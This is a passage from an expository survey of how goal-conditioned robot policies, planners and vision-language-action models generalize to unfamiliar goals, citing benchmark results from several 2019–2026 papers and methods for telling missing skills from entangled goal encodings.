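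A poorly chosen anchor can give worse results than using no anchor. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) applied the idea to whole tasks, including one that required extrapolating to polynomials of degree nine. The average squared error was 1.38 for an ordinary model, 0.73 with a well-chosen anchor and 4.67 with a random one. Using the nearest anchor without the difference gave 0.81, so most of the improvement came from finding a good anchor.

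Jung and colleagues adapted bilinear transduction to camera images in their Bilinear Flow Policy. A vision network, trained on other data and kept fixed, turns each image into a list of numbers that the method can subtract. A learned scorer picks an anchor from a similar stage of the task. The bilinear product is part of a generative model, so the policy can choose between several valid actions where the original method would average them. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, on goals not used in training, across seven simulated test settings.

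| Method | Exact positions | Camera images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard flow policy | 43 | 30 |
| Nearest demonstrations plus differences (DARP) | 36 | 28 |
| Policy with a built-in symmetry | 78 | 42 |
| Original bilinear transduction | 86 | 58 |
| Bilinear Flow Policy | 96 | 79 |

DARP, from *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026), also uses anchors and differences but does not combine them in a product. It compares each input with its nearest demonstrations, so its training probably contains few differences as large as those new goals require.

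With camera images, success was 76 percent with the unchanged vision network and 45 percent with an image encoder trained from scratch along with the policy. The standard policy gained nothing from the same vision network, so better image features alone don't explain the improvement. Success was also higher with learned anchor selection (81 percent) than with random anchors from the demonstrations (66 percent).

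On real robots, the original method reached 39 percent of untrained goals, about 11 percentage points fewer than the new one. The original method's anchor advances at the pace of the demonstration, so if the robot falls behind, the difference between them grows until it no longer resembles any in training, and the robot stops moving. The standard policy often failed earlier, while grasping a mug that was exactly where it had been in training, even though only the plate that served as the goal had moved. This suggests an entangled goal encoding, although the plate's new position also changed the camera image.

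The new method still fails more often when other things vary along with the goal. In simulation, a hand carried a ball to 99 percent of untrained targets when the ball always started in the same place, but to only 54 percent when the starting position varied by up to 10 centimeters in either direction. On the real robot, failures became more common as the plate moved farther from the training region.

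An operator can partly anticipate such failures by checking how well the training data cover the difference a new goal requires. Jung and colleagues found in tests that poorly covered differences tended to produce larger errors in the predicted actions. The method also needs goals in explicit coordinates, such as the position of a plate. Jung and colleagues leave goals given as images or written instructions to future work.

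## Planning at test time instead of acting directly

Bilinear transduction represents a new goal as a familiar goal plus a familiar difference, but the network still has to produce the right action in one step. An agent can also search before it acts. It can look for a chain of familiar short trips that ends at the goal, or use a learned model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead. Both methods break a hard problem into easier ones, but they still rely on trained networks, so a search can fail when it uses those networks outside their training range.

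### Searching a graph of stored states

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, added a search to an ordinary goal-conditioned agent. The agent trains with hindsight relabeling and a reward of −1 per step, without discounting. The value of a goal is then minus the number of steps to it, which gives a distance:

d(s,g) = −V(s,g)

The method, called SoRB, builds a graph from states in the agent's past experience. It estimates the distance from each state to every other and adds a directed edge wherever the estimate is below a fixed limit. At test time it adds the current state and the goal in the same way, and Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path from one to the other. The policy then receives the first waypoint on that path as its goal. Once the final goal is within the limit and closer than the next waypoint, the policy receives the final goal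 instead.

In the earlier block example, with a limit of four pushes, the graph might contain an arrow of three pushes from A to D and one of two pushes from D to H, but no arrow from A to H. The search joins the two arrows and sets D as the policy's goal, so the policy never has to act on the unfamiliar pair of A and H.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested SoRB in simulated houses, where the agent sees only camera images. In training, episodes lasted at most 20 steps and most goals were within 4 steps. With search, the agent reached about 90 percent of goals up to 20 steps away, while other methods' success rates fell quickly with distance. The team also trained an agent in 100 houses and tested it in 22 new ones. For goals 10 steps away, it succeeded almost 80 percent of the time with search and under 20 percent without. For goals 20 steps away, it succeeded 40 percent of the time with search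 and almost never without. The networks were not trained further, but the search needed data from each new house, in this case 1,000 random observations.

### False shortcuts

A shortest-path search favors pairs of states whose distance the network has underestimated. Eysenbach and colleagues call these false shortcuts wormholes. A thousand stored states form about a million ordered pairs, so if the network badly underestimates the distance for one pair in 10,000, the graph contains 100 wormholes. SoRB reduces the problem by combining the estimates of several separately trained networks, which raised success by 10 to 20 percent for goals at least 10 steps away.

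A later paper, *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Opryshko, Quan and colleagues, 2025), penalizes long jumps instead of forbidding them. A strict limit can leave the start and the goal in separate parts of the graph, with no path between them. The method gives an arrow a weight equal to its estimated length x if x is below a threshold τ, and x · 1000^(x/τ) otherwise. A jump of 2τ therefore has a weight of a million times its length, and the search takes it only if no chain of shorter trips exists.

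They applied this search to policies that had already finished training. On the giant ant maze with short training trips, it raised HIQL's success rate from 1.4 to 78.6 percent. On the matching humanoid maze, the rate rose from 4.4 to 78.1 percent, above the 26.5 percent that Zheng and colleagues reached without search. HIQL already generates its own subgoals, so the gain depended on choosing better ones. With long training trips in the ant maze, search made almost no difference (65.0 and 65.8 percent).

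The gains are plausible because the learned distances were consistent over short ranges. Violations of the triangle inequality averaged at most 3.1 steps for groups of three states within the threshold of each other, but more than 570 steps across all groups of three.

Opryshko and colleagues conclude that search helps most when a task requires joining trips, the policy is reliable over short distances, and the data include states between the start and the goal. Search brought no substantial gain on robot-arm tasks, which they attribute to test goals that lay outside the data. Graph search can therefore help an agent travel farther, but only using waypoints in regions it has already visited.

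The amount of computation depends on the number of states in the graph. With 1,000 states, SoRB needs about a million distance estimates to build the graph and about 2,000 more for each decision. The later method finds its path once per episode, in under a second.

### Planning in a learned model

A learned model can predict states that are not in memory. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, describe a simple version called PLDM. An encoder h turns an image of the current state into a list of numbers, z₀ = h(s₀), and a predictor f estimates how an action changes it:

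ẑₜ₊₁ = f(ẑₜ,aₜ)

Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted encodings and the encodings of the images that actually followed. The encoder could make this error zero by giving every image the same encoding. Extra loss terms prevent this by keeping the encodings varied and by training another network to infer each action from the encodings before and after it.

At test time, the planner tries many sequences of H actions, predicts the result of each, and looks for the sequence with the lowest cost:

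cost = ‖h(g) − ẑ₁‖ + ‖h(g) − ẑ₂‖ + … + ‖h(g) − ẑ_H‖

It carries out the first action or first few, observes the new state and plans again.

Only the cost function uses the goal, so a new goal doesn't make the predictor's input unfamiliar the way it would for a goal-conditioned policy. On the half circle, a predictor that has learned to add each action to the current position would let the planner reach (0,−10), even though no training goal was there. But the clean recordings contain hardly any downward moves, so the predictor might get those moves wrong. The world models that Nam and colleagues tested failed for a similar reason.

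### A comparison on new layouts and tasks

Sobal and colleagues compared PLDM with four goal-conditioned methods and with HILP. HILP learns an encoding where distance reflects the number of steps between states, and trains a policy to move in any direction within that encoding. In their basic test, a point has to travel between two rooms joined by one door. Each dataset had 3 million transitions. In the ordinary dataset, about 35 percent of trajectories passed through the door, while in a second dataset every trajectory stayed in one room. The table shows success rates in percent.

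| Method | Ordinary data | No trips through the door |
|---|---|---|
| PLDM (planning) | 79.6 | 34.4 |
| HILP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HIQL | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| GCIQL | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| Contrastive learning | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| Cloning | 86.0 | 8.4 |

The planner, PLDM, was the worst method on ordinary data. When the training data contained no trips through the door, it did better than the goal-conditioned methods, but its lead over HIQL was small compared with the variation between HIQL's training runs. HILP solved the task with both kinds of data without search, so planning is not the only way to join trips. The goal-conditioned methods also failed when training episodes lasted only 16 steps, while the longest routes needed about 90. PLDM and HILP did much better there.

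Planning had its clearest advantage in new mazes. On a single fixed maze, all six methods scored between 97 and 100 percent. The team also trained each method on 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts of a four-by-four grid and tested it on layouts it had never seen. Each dataset held a million transitions of random actions. The agents saw each maze from above, so the walls were part of the input. PLDM succeeded even after training on five layouts, while the other methods did worse as the test mazes differed more from the training mazes.

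A likely reason is that a wall stops the point the same way in every maze, while the best route changes with the layout. PLDM's predictor in this test was also a small convolutional network, which applies the same local rule everywhere in the image. That design suits mazes and may explain part of the advantage.

The team tested a new task in which another agent chased the point. They reversed the sign of PLDM's cost, so the planner moved away from the given state instead of toward it, and they also reversed HILP's direction of movement. Without retraining, PLDM escaped more often than HILP. The team left out the goal-conditioned methods because these can only pursue a goal, though such a method might still have escaped if another program had given it goals far from the chaser. The result shows that one model can serve opposite objectives, which bears on the orthogonality thesis.

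Planning was about 100 times slower than acting directly. A 200-step episode took 13.44 seconds with PLDM and 0.12 seconds with GCIQL. Sobal and colleagues caution that they tested only simple navigation, so the results may not carry over to physical robots.

### Robots that plan toward goal images

Robot tests have since exposed a weakness in measuring progress by similarity to a goal image. To move a cup, a gripper may first have to move away from its position in the goal image, which lowers the similarity. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead avoids this move and gets stuck.

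*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports this failure on a real Franka arm. The planner used V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model trained on unlabeled robot recordings. Given a single image of the finished scene, it never managed to pick up and place a cup or a box. Octo, a policy that acts directly, also scored zero on both tasks when given a goal image. The team then trained a second model on the same encodings to predict the result of a whole chunk of movement. A high-level planner searches over these chunks, and its first predicted state becomes the subgoal for the first planner. This raised the first planner's success rate to 70 percent with the cup and 60 percent with the box.

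The team also varied the distance to the goal in two simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block and crossing unfamiliar mazes. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Method | Block, 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps | Maze, 5–8 cells | 9–12 cells | 13–16 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL | 55 | 30 | 20 | 88 | 73 | 48 |
| One-level planner | 84 | 55 | 17 | 100 | 84 | 44 |
| Two-level planner | 89 | 78 | 61 | 100 | 95 | 83 |

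At the longest distances, the one-level planner did slightly worse than HIQL. One cause is that each prediction becomes the input to the next, so errors build up. If each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L, the error after H steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, this limit is 0.36 after 16 steps and 11.6 after 50. Replanning after each action starts from a fresh observation, but choosing each action still depends on a long prediction. To look two seconds ahead, the second model makes one prediction, while the ordinary model makes up to 16. The ordinary model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the second model was more accurate beyond about a second and a half.

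Longer plans also make the search harder. With five possible actions per step, there are about 10 million sequences of 10 steps and 95 trillion of 20, so a planner can try only a tiny fraction of them. Searching over chunks shortens the sequences, and the two-level planner succeeded at least as often with as little as a third of the computation.

Other systems rely on their designers to keep plans short. *DexLatentWorld* (2026), which controls robot hands, plans only five steps ahead and tries 256 sequences each time. To grasp an object, it first aims for a waypoint that the designers set 20 centimeters above the final hand position.

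Planning can fail even with a good model if the planner uses it poorly. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang (2026) tested navigation tasks where the direct route is misleading. Planning with the best cost function based on the model's encodings succeeded 26.5 percent of the time. Giving waypoints to a local controller instead raised success to between 78.8 and 92.7 percent, so the encodings were usable.

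Goal images are also hard to obtain for a task nobody has done yet. In *Grounded World Model*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead compare the predicted future with a written description of the task. Their system completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place steps on a real robot arm.

### Traps in learned values

A planner can replace the distance between encodings with a learned value function, which can account for detours, but learned values can also trap the agent. In *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, Bagatella and Martius (2023) define one such trap, the T-local optimum, as a state with a higher value than any other state the agent can reach in one step, even though a better state exists elsewhere. An agent that always moves to the reachable state with the highest value stays there if it can.

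Correct values contain no such traps. If the only reward is 1 on arrival, the value of a state before the goal is γ times the expected value of the next state after the best action. Since γ is below 1, at least one possible next state must have a higher value than the current one if the goal is reachable.

Suppose a network gives five neighboring positions in a corridor the values 0.50, 0.60, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.70, with the goal farther to the right. An agent at 0.60 stops because the values on both sides are lower. The nearest better position is three steps away, so three steps is the shortest lookahead that lets a planner escape this trap. An ordinary policy trained to maximize such values is equivalent to a planner that looks one step ahead. Bagatella and Martius proved that a planner with an exact model and search escapes such a trap only if it looks beyond it.

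Their agents gathered 200,000 transitions, about two hours of experience, by seeking out states that were hard to predict, and then learned from them. Planning 15 steps ahead usually beat the learned policy, and in most environments, attempts that avoided traps were more likely to succeed. In a large maze and a task of pressing buttons in order, some traps were too wide for the planner to get past. The team therefore built a graph of stored states, removed the long-range estimates and multiplied short-range values along paths to the goal. Planning with these corrected values raised success considerably on both tasks, but the correction adds computation, and a planner can still exploit errors in its model.

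### Reaching a subgoal in the wrong state

An agent can fail even with correct subgoals if each one specifies only a position. A car may reach a waypoint while facing a wall and be unable to turn in time. *A tale of two goals* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) traces this failure to training that treats each subgoal as the end of the task. The agent learns to arrive quickly but has no incentive to arrive with the right heading, speed or balance. Planning invariance doesn't hold here, because the best way to reach the waypoint depends on what comes after it.

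The agents received subgoals from an expert planner, so bad routes couldn't explain their failures. The proposed remedy is to give the policy the next two subgoals and reward it for reaching both. The table shows final success rates in percent.

| Task | Next subgoal only | Next two subgoals | Final goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a hallway | 20 | 100 | 86 |
| Ball in a winding maze | 98 | 100 | 2 |
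| Cart balancing a pole | 99 | 99 | 93 |
| Walking humanoid | 0 | 46 | 0 |

The humanoid with one subgoal might take too wide a step to reach it and then lose its balance. In the winding maze, the ball with one subgoal usually arrived, but it hit the walls at turns. It took 510 steps on average, compared with 335 for the ball with two subgoals.

Looking further ahead lowered the humanoid's success rate, to 18 percent when the second input was the third or fourth subgoal and to zero when it was the final goal. Serris and colleagues found that in the car task, the learned values became less accurate as the second goal moved farther away. Using the final goal also requires the policy to handle a much wider range of goals.

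## Large robot models given unfamiliar instructions

Vision-language-action models accept goals in words, which most people prefer to coordinates or waypoints. Each starts as a vision-language model trained on large collections of text and images, and then learns from robot recordings to produce movements. Those movements have to come from what the model learned about controlling a robot, even though a user can type any sentence as the goal, which makes the model's range seem far wider than that of an agent that takes coordinates.

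### From a sentence to a movement

The robot policy in *π0.7* has two main parts. A vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction. A second network, with 860 million parameters, uses that model's internal activations to generate the next 50 movements. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the network generates more. Any goal image passes through the same pretrained vision encoder as the camera images.

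The policy learns by behavioral cloning, with the instruction and any goal image in place of the goal g. Pretraining helps a model recognize that two differently worded sentences mean the same thing, even if the robot recordings contain only one of them, but it doesn't ensure that the robot's movements depend on the instruction. If each scene in the recordings comes with a single instruction, using the words barely improves the policy's imitation, as in the earlier cases of goal neglect. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) cites an audit of robot training data that found fewer than 2 percent of the instructions were linguistically unique.

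Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its four standard suites have ten tasks each, with 50 demonstrations per task. The best models now succeed in about 99 percent of attempts. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by tiny changes in where the objects start.

### The same goal in a changed scene

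In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten released models, keeping each goal the same and changing one other thing at a time, such as the camera's position, the arm's starting pose or the wording of the instruction. Without changes, Physical Intelligence's π0 completed 94.2 percent of attempts, and a version of the open model OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.6 percent. The team then trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 trajectories from varied scenes. The table shows success rates in percent after each change. The figures for π0.5, the successor to π0, come from separate tests in *CogACT2* (2026).

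| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied training | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 78.4 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 73.6 |
| Wording | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 80.8 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 96.2 |
| Background | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 84.5 |
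| All tests | 53.6 | 67.9 | 79.5 | 84.4 |

Varied training nearly solved the camera problem but did little for unfamiliar starting poses. The extra trajectories contained the kinds of change used in the tests, so the results are better evidence that practice with those changes helps than that the model can cope with new ones. π0.5 did much better than π0 with a moved camera or arm, but the two models differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of more data.

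Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, and it consistently succeeded less often than it would if the changes had independent effects. For example, if one change leaves 80 percent of a model's successes and another leaves 50 percent, independent effects would leave 40 percent when both occur.

Moving the object to be picked up hurt performance especially badly. In tests by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 failed at somewhat larger distances. The arm often reached toward where the object had been in training. When the team removed the object, the arm still made the grasping motion.

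The models depend on their cameras, even though this behavior looks like a memorized motion. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every view, success fell almost to zero. When they blacked out only the outside camera and left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded between 43 and 67 percent of the time. Black images are unlike anything in training, so the drop doesn't prove that the models normally correct their movements by sight. The results are consistent with a policy that recognizes a scene, starts the movement that went with it in training and makes small adjustments using the wrist camera.

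### A changed goal in the same scene

Rewording an instruction lowered success by 25 percentage points on average across the ten models, less than almost any other change did. The models may have understood the new wording or ignored the instruction. To find out which, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success barely changed on one suite, in which the arm picks up a named object, and fell substantially only on the suite of longer tasks.

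They then changed both the instruction and the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object. Zhou, Xu and colleagues similarly found that nonsense instructions such as "xxx" produced almost the same trajectory as the real ones.

The best-known scores from LIBERO-PRO are harder to interpret. According to *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), which collects published results, π0 scores 92.3 percent on the original tasks, 90.5 percent with reworded instructions and zero on new tasks. But *RageVLA* (2026) notes that some test programs give the robot the old instruction and then check whether it reached the new goal. A robot that followed its instructions perfectly would score zero on such a test. The rewording test would be meaningless too, since the wording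 wouldn't have changed. A zero on new tasks is therefore weak evidence unless the robot received the new instruction.

LangGap is a cleaner test. Hou and Zhao wrote 59 new tasks for LIBERO scenes, using the objects already on the table. They left the starting layout unchanged and checked in the simulator that each task was physically possible. They tested π0.5 on each task 20 times.

| Instruction | Tasks | Success (%) |
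|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 93.8 |
| Different object to move | 38 | 29.3 |
| Different place to put it | 13 | 0.0 |
| Different description of which object to move | 5 | 11.0 |
| Drawer action instead of moving an object | 3 | 31.7 |
| All new instructions | 59 | 21.4 |

Some of the tasks with a different object succeeded as often as 80 percent of the time, so the new instructions must have affected what the model did. The model failed all 260 attempts at tasks with a different destination, such as the stove instead of the plate. This kind of model scored 84.4 percent on LIBERO-Plus but failed on most new instructions in scenes it knew, so robustness to a changed scene is evidently a poor guide to how well a model follows a changed goal.

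Hou and Zhao also tried to fix the problem with more data. After training on 56 demonstrations of one new task, the model succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, so the movement itself was not too hard to learn. But a model trained on only one task can succeed without using the instruction. When they trained it on five new tasks and one original task, it succeeded in 28 percent of attempts at the new tasks. Adding the other original tasks lowered this to 4 percent, presumably because scenes with only one instruction again dominated the data.

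In the largest version, with 16 new tasks and all 40 original ones, success across all 59 new tasks was 20.4 percent, about the same as before the extra training. This shows that adding a few varied instructions to a dataset is not enough by itself. The training runs were small, on a single graphics card, and most tests used five or ten attempts per task, so the results leave open what a larger effort could achieve.

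Some newer systems do better. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) tested a policy based on video prediction on LIBERO-PRO tasks with redirected instructions. The policy succeeded 31 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the suite, compared with 1 or 2 percent in published results for π0.5. PatchWAM, introduced in *An Action Is Worth One Patch*, also combines a world model with a policy, but it scored only 5.0 percent on new tasks, against 98.4 percent on the originals, so video prediction can't be the whole explanation. Differences between test programs may account for part of the gap.

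Training a model to handle images better doesn't necessarily make it better at using language. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports a training method that made a model much less sensitive to visual changes but didn't fix its weaknesses with instructions and unfamiliar arm poses. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another model, ABot-M0, succeeded 83.9 percent of the time with reworded instructions, but cautions that such a result doesn't show that a model understands all variations in language.

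### New combinations of known parts

An instruction can be new even though every object, place and action in it is familiar. Luo and Wang (2026), in *GraphPoint*, built a benchmark called CoMani to isolate this case. One set of tasks combines three objects, three places and two relations, "on" and "to the right of", into 18 instructions. The policies trained on 12 of them. For each of the other six, training included the same object and place with the other relation. For example, a policy might train on putting the bowl to the right of the plate, then be tested on putting it on the plate. Luo and Wang matched the starting scenes wherever possible so that a policy couldn't tell from the images which relation the instruction asked for.

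A second set varied the action between putting, sweeping and rotating. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot performed the named action and reached the goal, so lifting a bowl that it should have swept was a failure. The table shows success rates in percent, from 30 attempts per task. DP3 is a smaller policy that uses three-dimensional points from the scene, and GraphPoint is the team's method.

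| Test | π0.5 | DP3 | GraphPoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 trained placements | 91.1 | 73.6 | 96.4 |
| 6 new placements | 48.3 | 57.2 | 80.0 |
| 7 trained actions | 97.6 | 83.3 | 90.5 |
| New: put the cream cheese to the right of the stove | 76.7 | 80.0 | 40.0 |
| New: sweep the bowl to the right of the plate | 96.7 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| New: rotate the cream cheese | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.7 |

π0.5 clearly recombined some of what it had learned, but unevenly. It put the wine bottle to the right of the plate 83 percent of the time and on the cabinet only 7 percent, although both were new combinations. A single average for "compositional generalization" would hide this.

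GraphPoint gives the policy much more structure. A separate language model splits the instruction into the object to move, the place, the action and the relation, and a vision model finds the two items in the camera image. The policy receives them as sets of points measured from the gripper and predicts the gripper's path. With absolute positions instead, success fell from 96.4 to 92.5 percent on trained placements and from 80 to 25 percent on new ones. Splitting the instruction mattered less, since the policy still scored 77.2 percent on new placements when it received the whole subtask instruction. The benefit therefore came largely from how the method represents the scene, including work that other models do before the policy acts.

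CoMani also tests whether robots can carry out three familiar subtasks in a row after practicing each one separately. Each policy received only the current subtask's instruction, and the simulator signaled when to move on. π0.5 almost always finished the first subtask but never the second. GraphPoint finished all three in 50.8 percent of attempts. Its success rate was 82.5 percent when every subtask had been in training and 5 percent in the one sequence with two new subtasks.

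Misunderstood instructions probably don't explain all of π0.5's failures here. In two of the sequences, it had trained on every instruction but had never started the second subtask with the arm and objects where the first had left them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues saw a related failure when they combined two steps in one instruction. A model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but consistently failed when asked to do one and then the other.

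Sun, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Riemann-1.0*, tested their own model on real robots. It had learned from more than 200,000 hours of human and robot data and had practised stacking colored cubes and tidying dishes. When asked to put a cube in a bowl or on a plate, it succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, and π0.5 succeeded in 6. When the instruction also specified colors and the order of several placements, their model succeeded in 5 attempts and π0.5 in 3. With only ten attempts per task, these differences between the models could easily be chance. The drop for the longer instruction is in line with the CoMani results, though the longer task also gave the robot more chances to fail.

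### Movements that no demonstration contains

The rotation task in CoMani is further from the training data than the other new instructions. In training, the arm had turned a stove knob and moved the cream cheese, but had never turned the cream cheese. π0.5 and DP3 failed this task every time, but they did better than GraphPoint on the two new combinations of putting and sweeping, so GraphPoint's higher average on new actions comes entirely from rotation. Its success at rotation shows that the demonstrations contained enough information to learn the movement, at least for a policy with the right structure.

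Many "new" tasks for large robot models require little new movement from the arm. Sun and colleagues asked their robot to put a Rubik's cube in a box and a towel in a basin, using objects that had not appeared in its final training on the real robot. It succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts with the cube and 7 of 10 with the towel, better on average than when it had to recombine familiar cubes and dishes. The robot had already practised picking up cubes and handling clothes, so these tests mostly required it to recognize an unfamiliar object and apply a familiar grasp.

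Physical Intelligence makes the strongest claims, describing the capabilities of *π0.7* as emergent. Some of its tests reverse habits in the training data. In the recordings, robots put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin, and they moved food from the fridge to the microwave. The company asked for the reverse in both cases, and π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6. It needed generated subgoal images for the microwave task, so understanding the instruction was apparently not enough to produce the right movements. The bin test needs almost no new movement, since the robot can grasp each item as before and drop it in the other bin.

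This ability is limited on longer tasks. According to the company, simply asking the robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not work. When a person gave it one step at a time, such as opening the air fryer, it could do new kitchen tasks for which the company had collected no robot demonstrations. The team then trained a high-level network on these spoken steps, and the robot did about as well without the person. It had learned no new movements in between, so it had lacked a sequence of nearby goals, like an agent that needs a planner to supply waypoints.

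Folding shirts on a different robot is better evidence that π0.7 produced a new movement. The company had recorded shirt folding mostly on small, light arms, where operators often tilted the gripper to pick up the cloth. On a larger, heavier pair of arms with no laundry recordings, π0.7 gripped the cloth from above and succeeded 80 percent of the time. Ten expert operators, also new to folding shirts with those arms, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. The model's grip differed from the one in the shirt demonstrations, but it may have learned it from other tasks on the larger arms.

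The company also tested the effect of data diversity by training two models on equal amounts of data. It trained one without the 20 percent of robot data that covered the most varied tasks, and the other without a random 20 percent. The second model did significantly better on new short tasks. In a separate test on laundry, adding lower-quality recordings could make the model worse unless each one was labeled for its speed, quality and mistakes. With the labels, performance kept improving as the dataset grew.

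π0.7 still succeeds less often on unfamiliar tasks, typically 60 to 80 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent on many familiar ones. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that it can't be sure which tasks are truly unfamiliar, because related movements may appear in its data under another label or as part of another task. Benchmark labels can be unclear too. Riemann-1.0 scored 56.3 percent on a group of simulated kitchen tasks called "Composite-Unseen" and 56.0 percent on the "Composite-Seen" group. But Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the benchmark's target tasks before testing, so "unseen" may mean only that the tasks were absent from the earlier training.

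## Telling missing skills from misuse of the goal

If an agent lacks a skill, no goal or sequence of goals will produce the movement it needs, whereas at least one will if the agent has the skill but its goal encoding is entangled. It is easier to prove that a skill exists than that it is missing, because one sequence of goals that reliably gets a robot to its target is enough to prove the robot has the skill, but after a hundred sequences have failed, another might still work.

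Suppose a legged robot trains in a long, straight, level corridor. Every training attempt starts at the 0-meter mark, with a goal at most 10 meters away. The network receives the positions of the robot and the goal, both measured from that mark. After training, the robot reaches 90 percent of goals at 10 meters but only 5 percent at 20 meters, so its η (the fraction of success that remains when the distance doubles) is about 0.06. This example is hypothetical, but Myers and colleagues tested a simulated ant over similar distances.

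### Success on trained goals

A failure at 20 meters is hard to interpret without the success rate on trained goals. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) trained agents on an open eight-by-eight grid. Any cell could be a training goal, so no test goal was out of range. Even so, the agents succeeded on only 44 percent of start-goal pairs, averaged over 20 training runs. Individual runs scored between 26 and 67 percent, although they differed only in their random seeds. If such an agent reached 40 percent of out-of-range goals, leaving the range would have lowered its success rate only slightly. Training lasted only 500 episodes, with one round of updates after each, so longer training might have raised the scores.

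Dash also examined where the agents went when they failed. With exploration switched off, an agent always makes the same move from a given cell toward a given goal. The next cell is therefore

f_g(s) = T(s, π_g(s))

where π_g(s) is the agent's move from cell s toward goal g, and T gives the cell where that move ends. Drawing an arrow from each cell to the next gives a functional graph, in which every cell has exactly one outgoing arrow. Because the grid is finite, every path eventually returns to a cell it has already visited and then repeats the same loop. The loop may be the goal itself, a cell where the agent keeps pushing against the edge of the grid, or a cycle of several cells.

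Local goal support is the fraction of the goal's neighboring cells from which the agent steps directly into the goal. If it does so from two of four neighbors, the support is 0.5. If the support is zero, the agent can't reach the goal from any other cell, however many steps it has, because it moves only between adjacent cells and so must enter the goal from a neighbor.

Dash counted a goal as a failure if the agent reached it from fewer than a quarter of the other cells. About half of the 1,280 combinations of training run and goal failed. A rule that predicted failure whenever local support was 0.5 or less was correct for 92.1 percent of the failures it predicted (precision) and identified 92.9 percent of the actual failures (recall).

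High support doesn't guarantee success, because cells farther from the goal may lead into another loop. Goals with full support had an average success rate of 91.5 percent. But for 34 goals away from the edges, all four neighbors led into the goal and the agent still succeeded from fewer than three quarters of the starting cells. The average success rate for these 34 was 58.7 percent.

These agents could move in all four directions and always chose the cell with the highest estimated value for the goal. Their failures therefore came from wrong estimates, not a missing movement. A similar check on the corridor robot would start it one meter from the 20-meter mark. This wouldn't prove the same thing, because a robot can arrive in countless positions and postures. But if the robot can't cover even the last meter, distance alone can't explain its failure.

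### Giving the robot nearer goals

The experimenter can set the goal to 10 meters and then, once the robot arrives, to 20. If each half of the trip succeeds 90 percent of the time and the halves are independent, the robot should complete 81 percent of trips (0.9 × 0.9). A success rate near 81 percent would show that the robot had the skill but that the distant goal didn't trigger it. If the rate stayed near 5 percent, that would be evidence of a missing skill, although the robot could also be misreading the second goal.

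The choice of waypoints affects the result. Generated subgoals raised the success rate of Haramati and colleagues' three-cube policy from 25.0 to 64.3 percent, but only to 46.3 percent when the team stopped filtering out subgoals that were too far away. Without the filter, the policy would have looked less skilled than it was. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that judging whether a target is reachable depends on the agent's capabilities. An agent that picks its own waypoints may therefore fail because it picks bad ones.

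Waypoints can also make a robot look more capable than it is. In a maze, whoever places the waypoints has already found the route, so success shows only that the robot can follow it. The corridor avoids this problem because it has only one route.

The corridor robot might also arrive at the 10-meter mark off balance. Every training attempt began with the robot standing still, so it may never have learned to keep walking from that posture. If it then failed in the second half, the missing skill would be recovering its balance rather than walking farther.

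### Making the relative task familiar

When the robot sets off from the waypoint, 20 is still a goal it never received in training. The experimenter can fix this by shifting the start, the goal and the scene together, so that the robot receives a familiar task. In a uniform corridor, resetting the position reading to zero at the 10-meter mark is enough. The input then changes from "at 10, go to 20" to "at 0, go to 10", while the required movement stays the same. If the robot stalls without the reset but walks on with it, it had the skill and the unfamiliar input caused the failure.

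The reset changes both the robot's position reading and the goal, so it can't show which of the two caused the failure. Testing new starts and new goals separately, as Yang and colleagues did with the sliding puck, helps distinguish them. The reset test also depends on the second half of the corridor being like the first. If the floor slopes upward after 10 meters, the robot faces an unfamiliar physical task even though its inputs are familiar.

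### Retraining only the goal encoder

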